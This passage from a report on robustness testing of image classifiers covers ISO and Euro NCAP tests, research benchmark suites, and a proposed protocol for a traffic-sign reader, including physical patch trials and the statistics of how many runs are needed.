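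| 2, formal methods | Standard, 2023 | Defines a range of inputs and tries to prove a property over it |
| 3, statistical methods | Draft, December 2025 | Chooses disturbances, data and thresholds, then measures failures or lost accuracy |

In all three, the tester sets the pass mark. Part 1, ISO's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), describes a six-step procedure in which the tester returns to an earlier step after a failed test. The tester may then add goals or change metrics, among other corrections. This helps when the original test was badly designed, but it also lets a tester keep changing the test until the network passes.

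ISO's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks — Part 2* (2023) covers the kind of mathematical proof used in geometric certificates. One of its examples is a proof that a network still labels a picture "car" after any rotation of up to five degrees. It also explains how to describe a network's domain, the range of inputs the network should handle. A face detector's domain might include only faces that are at least 40 pixels wide and high and more than 70% visible.

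Part 3 is the closest to the benchmarks in this field. Voting on the draft closed on 28 April 2026, as the Serbian standards institute's page for ISO's draft records. In the draft, ISO (2025) requires testers to choose and justify their thresholds before the assessment, which closes much of the loophole in Part 1. For one of its methods, the rule amounts to

drop = accuracy in expected conditions − accuracy in unexpected conditions,

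and the system counts as robust if the drop is below a threshold T.

This limit on the drop in accuracy can favour the worse network. In Taori and colleagues' example, the network that falls from 80% to 75% would pass a ten-point limit and the one that falls from 90% to 76% would fail, although the second labels more of the shifted pictures correctly. Also requiring a minimum accuracy on the shifted pictures would prevent this.

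The result also depends on whether the tester searches for bad cases. The CIFAR-10 network that Engstrom and colleagues trained on random rotations and shifts would pass a five-point threshold when tested on random rotations and shifts, but would fail it by a wide margin if the tester searched for the worst ones. Both tests fit the draft's general description, so a certificate that reads only "robust to rotation" would omit the most important fact, which is whether the tester searched for the worst cases.

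The draft usefully requires testers to examine disturbances separately where possible, then test "meaningful combinations". They can't test every combination, since the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions alone form 105 pairs, or 2,625 settings if each corruption has five severities. The draft leaves the selection to the tester, who has to know which conditions occur together at the site. For a harbour camera, fog with low light probably matters more than frost with zoom blur.

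It also distinguishes two types of test data, which match existing benchmarks. Pairs of pictures that differ only in the condition being tested, such as a clear photograph and its foggy copy, isolate the effect of that condition. Two separately collected sets, such as ImageNet and ObjectNet, show the effect of a more realistic change but mix several causes. After deployment, the operator must regularly collect new data and test the network against the same thresholds.

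The draft's guidance on attacks is weak. It suggests measuring how often a network errs under a fixed maximum perturbation and names FGSM and PGD among the possible methods. In Gupta and Passerone's experiment, the choice between those two attacks alone changed accuracy by 81 points. The draft doesn't require PGD, the stronger of the two, nor does it require an attack adapted to the defence or any physical test.

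*Lost in Vagueness* (2025) calls Part 1, at that time the only international robustness standard the EU had adopted, "highly generic", and argues that the right tests and thresholds depend on a system's purpose and surroundings. This is a good argument against setting one pass mark for every product, because a brief error has very different consequences in a photo app and a medical scanner. It is a weaker argument for letting each provider choose its own tests and thresholds, since a standard for one kind of product could fix the conditions and minimum scores, as car-safety testers do.

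### Euro NCAP's robustness layers

The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) crashes and test-drives new cars and publishes star ratings. The rating is voluntary (European Transport Safety Council, *Euro NCAP*, 2026), but buyers use it, so carmakers have a commercial reason to do well.

In 2026 Euro NCAP added "robustness layers", variations on its standard crash-avoidance scenarios. In *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, Palao, Schram and colleagues say the aim is to reward systems that work under realistic variation and not only in "idealized test conditions". Researchers also criticize image benchmarks for relying on idealized conditions.

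Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026), issued in July, groups the variations for frontal collisions under five headings:

| Variation | Nearest condition in image testing |
|---|---|
| Speed | None for still images, though it shortens the time available to detect an object |
| Initial position offset | Spatial distortion |
| Infrastructure and clutter | Distribution shift, through a changed background |
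| Obstruction and obscuration | Partly hidden objects |
| Glare | Corruption |

In one of the speed tests in Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* (2026), an adult-sized dummy crosses from the near side of the road at 8 km/h, about the pace of a slow jog. Roughly 19 of the 27 pages on frontal collisions cover clutter, so the car's surroundings get far more detail than glare. The headings do not include rain, fog, snow or deliberate attacks, though weather has its own section under the general test conditions, alongside the test track and the surroundings.

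The procedure starts with a claim about how the car will perform across the layers, and a test laboratory then checks that claim under the set conditions. Frontal collisions are worth 60 of the 100 points for crash avoidance, according to *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme*. The laboratory tests the whole car, so a good score doesn't prove that the camera's network copes with glare, because radar may have detected the pedestrian instead. This hardly matters to a buyer, but a developer who wants to reuse the network in a car without radar can't rely on the score.

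Carmakers can also train for published test conditions, as developers can for those in ImageNet-C. This seems less risky for cars, because learning to brake in glare is useful in itself, but the score may still overstate how well a car handles conditions outside the test.

Since 2022, new types of car in the EU have had to include intelligent speed assistance, which tells the driver the speed limit. ETSC reports that from 2026 Euro NCAP also checks how accurate this information is in ordinary driving on public roads. Some signs there are dirty, tilted or half-hidden, so testers don't have to simulate these conditions. Many of these systems also use digital maps, so this test, too, measures more than the camera's performance.

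### The US investigation of crashes in poor visibility

American regulators have instead approached the problem by looking at crashes. In October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's driver-assistance system Full Self-Driving, covering about 2.4 million cars. The agency had reports of four crashes in which a car with the system switched on entered an area where visibility was poor because of conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another reportedly injured someone.

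NHTSA aimed to assess whether the system can detect poor visibility and respond appropriately. Standard corruption benchmarks don't measure this, because they require a network to label every foggy picture, whereas a car can also slow down or hand control back to the driver. Suppose a network misses 40% of obstacles in thick fog, but the car recognises thick fog 95% of the time and slows down safely. If the two kinds of failure are independent, the car misses 2% of obstacles in thick fog without slowing down (0.05 × 0.40). The failures may well be related, since dust that hides a pedestrian could also hide the signs that visibility is poor. The ISO draft covers this kind of protection and describes testing how well a system detects inputs outside its domain.

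The four crashes show why a regulator might want evidence of how a car performs in glare, fog and dust before it goes on sale. Calculating a failure rate would require knowing how far the cars had driven in similar conditions. Opening a preliminary evaluation does not mean the regulator has found a defect, and the investigation does not show that a benchmark caused the crashes or that a better corruption score would have prevented them.

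### The four conditions in official tests

In the table, "required" means that anyone running the test or following the rule must cover the condition, and "mentioned" means that the text names the condition but lets the tester decide whether to cover it. The US investigation isn't included because it sets no test.

| Condition | AI Act, Article 15 | ISO/IEC 24029 | Euro NCAP 2026, crash avoidance |
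|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | Absent by name, within the general duty on errors and the environment | Mentioned | Required in part, through changed clutter |
| Corruption | Absent by name, within the same general duty | Mentioned, including noise, lighting and weather | Required for glare; rain and fog absent from the list of variations |
| Spatial distortion | Absent by name | Mentioned, with rotation as an example | Required in part, through changed starting positions |
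| Physical attack | Adversarial examples required "where appropriate"; physical form absent | Adversarial examples mentioned; physical form absent from the Part 3 draft | Absent from the list of variations |

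## A test protocol that covers the missing conditions

None of the official tests covers all four missing conditions, and neither do the research suites that combine several kinds of test. But the suites supply many of the datasets a fuller test would need, and they show how much the method of combining scores can affect the result.

### Suites that combine several conditions

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, tested 55 ImageNet networks with a suite called ARES-Bench. It includes eight digital attacks and ten image datasets, among them ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-C and the hard viewpoints of ImageNet-V. They plotted accuracy under attack against the size of the permitted change instead of choosing one limit. Two earlier studies had disagreed about whether transformers resist attacks better than convolutional networks,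 and Liu and colleagues attribute this to the different limits the studies used.

ARES-Bench takes a plain average over the ten sets of pictures, so a drop in that average doesn't show how much of the loss came from natural changes. Three of the sets are ImageNet's own validation pictures, the same pictures with revised labels, and ImageNetV2. Adversarial training lowered ResNet-50's average from 34.1% to 30.2%, but these three sets account for about three quarters of the loss. On the other seven, the average fell only from 17.1% to 15.7%, because gains on drawings and restyled pictures offset part of the losses on ObjectNet and corruptions. For ConvNeXt-S, a newer network, about two thirds of the loss came from those seven sets.

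*RobustART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) compared 49 network designs with closely matched training. Besides attacks and natural changes, it tested "system noise", which comes from the software that decodes and resizes a picture before the network receives it. It used a separate measure for each kind of change, plus a worst-case score that covers all the attacks together.

Rankings often reversed between tests. Swin transformers did better than standard vision transformers on natural changes but worse under attack. The transformer DeiT beat the convolutional network ResNeXt under PGD attacks with a limit of 0.5/255 but lost to it at 2/255.

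*EasyRobust*, a toolkit by Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), runs AutoAttack and seven shifted or altered versions of the ImageNet test but doesn't combine the scores. Its published results list adversarially trained networks in one table, with AutoAttack scores, and networks trained for natural changes in another, without them. Readers therefore can't look up how one network does on both kinds of test.

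Spratling (2023), in *A Comprehensive Assessment Benchmark for Rigorously Evaluating Deep Learning Image Classifiers*, uses one measure for five kinds of data: clean pictures, corrupted pictures, attacked pictures, pictures of classes absent from training, and meaningless patterns. A network may reject a picture when its confidence falls below a threshold. A rejection counts as correct if the network's label would have been wrong, or if the picture shows none of the classes used in training. The threshold is set so that the network accepts 95% of the clean pictures it labels correctly. The final score is the average over the five kinds of data.

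RobustBench's top CIFAR-100 network for ℓ∞ attacks accepted and labelled about 94% of the meaningless patterns, a weakness that the benchmark doesn't test for.

Counting refusals as correct can make a network look safer than it is. One adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network labelled 54% of attacked pictures correctly, averaged over two attacks, but scored 69% on Spratling's measure because that measure also gives credit for refusals. Refusals are useful if a person can take over, but a self-driving car still has to act when its network refuses to classify a stop sign.

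| Suite | Distribution shift | Corruption | Spatial distortion | Physical attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARES-Bench, Liu and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes, mainly new viewpoints | No |
| RobustART, Tang and colleagues | Partly, through hard photographs | Yes | Small changes only | No |
| EasyRobust, Mao and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Only mixed with other changes | No |
| Five kinds of data, Spratling | Unknown classes only | Yes | Only within some corruption sets | No |

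Mao and colleagues name an existing dataset of adversarial patches as a possible addition to their toolkit. Adding it would help, but tests with digital patches would still omit the effects of printing and photographing them.

### The protocol in order

The following protocol combines these four suites, the draft ISO standard and the experiments on each condition. None of the suites includes all of the protocol's steps.

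1. Describe where the network will be used. The description should cover the places, cameras, speeds and weather, the smallest object that the network must recognise, and anyone who might gain from fooling it.

2. Choose the conditions from that description, and set the pass marks before testing. Software can help to find conditions that people overlook. The method of Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues (2026), in *SEFAR*, starts from a written rule, for example that a car must not accelerate when another vehicle is within ten metres in the same lane. An image generator changes details that shouldn't matter, and a second model looks for what the failures have in common. The search then continues with finer changes. In one driving test, failures clustered around certain colours of the vehicle ahead, including teal, which wasn't on the original list. In a test with Mars rover pictures, simulated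 dust storms caused failures in a network that had to detect large rocks, and the existing data contained no dust storms.

3. Test each condition alone at several strengths, including some beyond what the description predicts. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, added noise to handwritten digits in ten equal steps. The small, ordinarily trained networks that did best at step four averaged 77.8% accuracy there, 47.7% at step five and 26.5% at step six. Somebody who stopped testing at step four would have had little warning.

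4. Test pairs of conditions that occur together. Photographs taken in the dark are noisier, so Li and colleagues also made a version of CIFAR-10 that combines darkness with noise. A result well below what independent effects would leave, as with the robot models in LIBERO-Plus, reveals a weakness that neither test found alone.

5. Report average accuracy for conditions that arise by chance and worst-case accuracy for conditions that an opponent can choose. Rotation may need both, because a loose camera mount and an attacker produce very different errors.

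6. Keep some test conditions secret, or create new ones for each round. Strange distortions like those in LAION-C can serve here for as long as developers don't train on them.

7. Check the test pictures against the training data. Large collections often absorb smaller ones, so the check has to include the sources from which each collection was assembled.

8. Attack the network itself, with its defence switched on, and assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. Some of these attacks should start from foggy or newly collected pictures, as in OODRobustBench.

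9. Repeat the most important attacks with real objects and a real camera, and record what the whole product does as well as what the network outputs.

### Testing a sign reader for delivery vans

Suppose a company has trained a sign-recognition network on German street pictures and wants to use it in delivery vans in Belgium. One part of the network finds signs and another names them, and the van shows the result to the driver. The company must choose test data for each condition.

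For distribution shift, the company could use TS-1M, a collection of more than a million sign pictures in 454 classes that Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) gathered from around the world in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*. To test transfer to a new dataset, they train a separate network without that dataset and, if it belongs to one region, without other pictures from that region. The company should leave Belgian pictures out of training in the same way. TS-1M's images are mostly close crops of signs, so they test only whether a network can classify signs. To test whether it can also find them, the company could use the 100,000 whole street scenes from around the world in *The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification* (2019).

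For corruption, *CURE-TSR* (Temel, Kwon and colleagues, 2017) provides cropped pictures of 14 types of traffic sign with 12 kinds of damage at five strengths. The test uses 3,334 real pictures for each combination of damage and strength, or 200,040 in all. Simple classifiers lost at most a few points in darkness, but at least 30% under the mildest codec errors, which displace parts of a video picture. Codec errors matter for remote driving over a video link, but much less for a van that processes its own camera's pictures.

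Using CURE-TSR and TS-1M together is risky because the real pictures in CURE-TSR come from BelgiumTS, a Belgian collection that is also one of TS-1M's sources. If the company trained its network on all of TS-1M, the training data might have included undamaged versions of the pictures in the corruption test.

The plan below uses real datasets, but the ranges and the numbers of drives are only illustrative.

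| Condition | Data or trial | Measure | Number of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | German pictures held back from training | Accuracy | 5,000 signs |
| Distribution shift | Belgian pictures in TS-1M | Accuracy on sign types used in both countries | All suitable pictures |
| Corruption | CURE-TSR | Accuracy for each type and strength | 200,040 pictures |
| Paired corruptions | Darkness with noise, rain with a dirty lens | Accuracy compared with independent effects | 2 pairs × 25 settings × 3,334 pictures |
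| Spatial distortion by chance | Random rotations up to 10 degrees, with small shifts | Average accuracy | 10 versions of 1,000 signs |
| Spatial distortion by search | A grid over the same range | Share of signs correct in every version | 775 versions of 1,000 signs |
| Rendered patch | REAP, with new patches designed for this network | Attack success by sign type and distance | Up to 14,651 signs |
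| Printed patch | Three patches and one ordinary sticker on a closed road | Share of approaches on which the van never shows the sign | 59 approaches for each |
| Whole van, no attack | Ordinary drives in Belgium by day and night | Share of signs shown correctly and in time | 300 signs on different roads |

The company should pass every test picture through the van's own decoding and resizing software, because Tang and colleagues found that networks differ in how well they tolerate changes in these steps. For the printed patches, it should also record the distance and angle of every frame. These records show roughly the distances and angles at which each patch works, and whether the van's network resisted the patch or its memory made up for the network's mistake. The ordinary sticker should be the same size as the patches so that the comparison is fair.

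Before booking a test road, the company could use the video version of the Belgian data from *Traffic Sign Detection under Challenging Conditions* (2019). It has 2,989 videos of 300 frames each, with the type and strength of the damage labelled. With these videos, the company could measure how often the system reads a sign at least once while there is still time to react.

A network's accuracy can vary widely between test conditions. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026) tested a ResNet-18 on the German traffic sign dataset GTSRB. Its accuracy was 96.0% on clean signs, 75.8% with hostile lighting, 61.4% with hostile shadows and 50.4% with the sticker attack of Eykholt and colleagues. The paper's new training method, LAMDA, which uses written descriptions of the signs, raised accuracy by 12.5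 percentage points with shadows and 4.4 with stickers.

The attacks were designed against a different network and stayed the same for every defence, so these are transfer results. Under the protocol, the company would have to design new shadows and stickers against the network that LAMDA produced before relying on the gains.

### How many runs a physical trial needs

The formula from the decal test on model vehicles applies here too. If the runs are independent and equally likely to succeed, the highest success rate that n failures in a row can't rule out, at the usual 95% confidence, comes from

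(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For three runs, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3) = 1 − 0.37 = 0.63. An attack that fails three times out of three could still have a true success rate of 63%.

To find the number of runs needed to show a rate below 5%, set p to 0.05 and solve for n:

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4.

The company therefore needs 59 runs without a success.

| Runs, all without a success | Highest success rate not ruled out |
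|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If the attack succeeds once in the 59 runs, the trial hasn't shown a rate below 5%. The company can't add runs until the figures look better, because repeated checking raises the chance of passing by luck. It could plan from the start to allow one success, but would then need 93 runs.

We learn equally little from three runs of a successful attack. In the study of four commercial cars, two patterns hid a stop sign in all three runs. An attack with a success rate of p has a p³ chance of succeeding three times in a row. That chance is 5% when p is 37%, so each result shows only that the true rate is probably above 37%.

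Small trials also provide weak evidence for comparing defences. Suppose an ordinary network classifies 6 of 16 attacked signs correctly and a defended one classifies 12 correctly. Even if the results were independent, two equally good methods would differ by at least this much about 7% of the time.

The company should also print each pattern several times and vary the day, the light and the speed between runs. If it drives past the same printed patch 59 times on one sunny afternoon, it learns only about that print, road and light. Spreading the runs over six afternoons is better, but if all the runs on each afternoon gave the same result, the trial would contain only six independent results. If none of those were successes, the true success rate could still be as high as 39%.

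### What an average can hide

Spratling's results for five ways of training a CIFAR-10 network show how much the average can differ from the weakest result. In the table, the mean covers the five kinds of data, and the last two columns give the weakest of them. PixMix and RegMixup are methods of blending training images.

| Training | Mean | Weakest score | Weakest kind of data |
|---|---|---|---|
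| PixMix | 74.3% | 5.6% | Attacked pictures |
| RegMixup | 69.9% | 14.8% | Attacked pictures |
| Ordinary | 63.0% | 3.6% | Attacked pictures |
| Added noise | 62.4% | 29.6% | Attacked pictures |
| Adversarial training | 59.5% | 13.3% | Meaningless patterns |

PixMix gets only about one attacked picture in 18 right, but it has the best mean because it scores between 85% and almost 100% on the other four kinds of data. If the methods are ranked by their weakest scores instead, PixMix falls from first to fourth. Adversarial training has the lowest mean but is by far the best of the five on attacked pictures, at 68.6%.

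The company could face the same choice with two sign readers. All the figures here are invented.

| Condition | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | 96% | 84% |
| Corruption | 94% | 82% |
| Spatial distortion | 94% | 83% |
| Printed patches | 40% | 71% |
| Average | 81% | 80% |
| Worst row | 40% | 71% |

The network that leads by one point on average trails by 31 points against patches, so anyone who publishes a single score should print the worst condition's score beside it and include the full table. Both scores fit on a short line, such as "81% on average, 40% with printed patches."

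The worst row can't replace the table either. It depends on how hard the testers made each test, and it may describe a condition that hardly matters to a particular buyer. Its score also tends to fall below the true accuracy when there are many rows with little data in each. Suppose a network's true accuracy is 80% in all 60 settings of a corruption test. With 100 independent pictures per setting, the lowest measured score would typically be about 71%. With 3,334 pictures per setting, it would be about 78%. The pictures in CURE-TSR come from only 49 videos, so many of them are alike and the real uncertainty is larger than in this calculation.

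### Cost, tuning and weights

The digital part of the protocol takes little computing time, apart from designing the attacks. The rows with a fixed number of ordinary, corrupted or distorted pictures total about 1.16 million pictures, which a computer classifying 1,000 a second would finish in about 20 minutes. Designing strong attacks takes much longer, but attacking only a sample of the pictures can reduce the work. Spratling attacked only 1,000 pictures for each large ImageNet network, which leaves a margin of error of about three percentage points.

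Physical trials are the main expense. Four patterns with 59 approaches each make 236 approaches, which take about 24 hours at six minutes each. The company can save money by doing the digital tests first, because a network that fails in ordinary rain needs more work before anyone prints a patch. It can also use REAP to choose which patches to print. A company that still can't afford the trial should keep its row in the table and write "not tested".

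Developers may also tune their networks to a published test. Mao and colleagues tested nine ResNet-50s. The one trained on restyled pictures scored 59.4% on a test made of similar pictures, while the other eight scored between 7% and 15%. The same network had the lowest score of the nine on ObjectNet, which contains household objects in odd positions. It had learned the restyling, which is useful if the network will be used on such pictures, but the benefit didn't carry over to ObjectNet.

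Secret tests and new photographs are the best protection against tuning. Generated tests like those of Mozumder and colleagues can supply new conditions faster than photographers can, but a generator may change something it was supposed to preserve. If it turns a 50 sign into an 80 while adding snow, a network that correctly reads 80 will be marked wrong. People should therefore check a sample of the pictures, especially those the network failed on.

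The hardest objection is that nobody has agreed how much weight each condition deserves. The choice matters even within a single benchmark, since Dünkel and colleagues found that networks' rankings changed from one ImageNet-C corruption to another. For conditions that arise by chance, the company can use its vans' own records. Suppose that they spend 80% of their time in clear weather, 15% in rain and 5% in fog, and that the network's accuracy is 98%, 90% and 60% in these conditions. The expected accuracy is

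0.80 · 98 + 0.15 · 90 + 0.05 · 60 = 94.9%.

Fog causes about two fifths of the errors in a twentieth of the driving time, so it still needs its own row.

Attacks have no such natural weight, because their frequency depends on what attackers expect to gain. The company can instead calculate how much weight would change its decision. Let w be the weight on printed patches in the comparison of networks A and B, with the rest shared equally among the other three conditions. A averages 94.7% on those three and B averages 83%, so the two networks tie when

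94.7 · (1 − w) + 40 · w = 83 · (1 − w) + 71 · w,

which gives w = 0.27. Network A comes out ahead if patches get less than 27% of the weight, and network B if they get more. The company doesn't have to settle on an exact weight, only on whether patches deserve more or less than about a quarter of the total.
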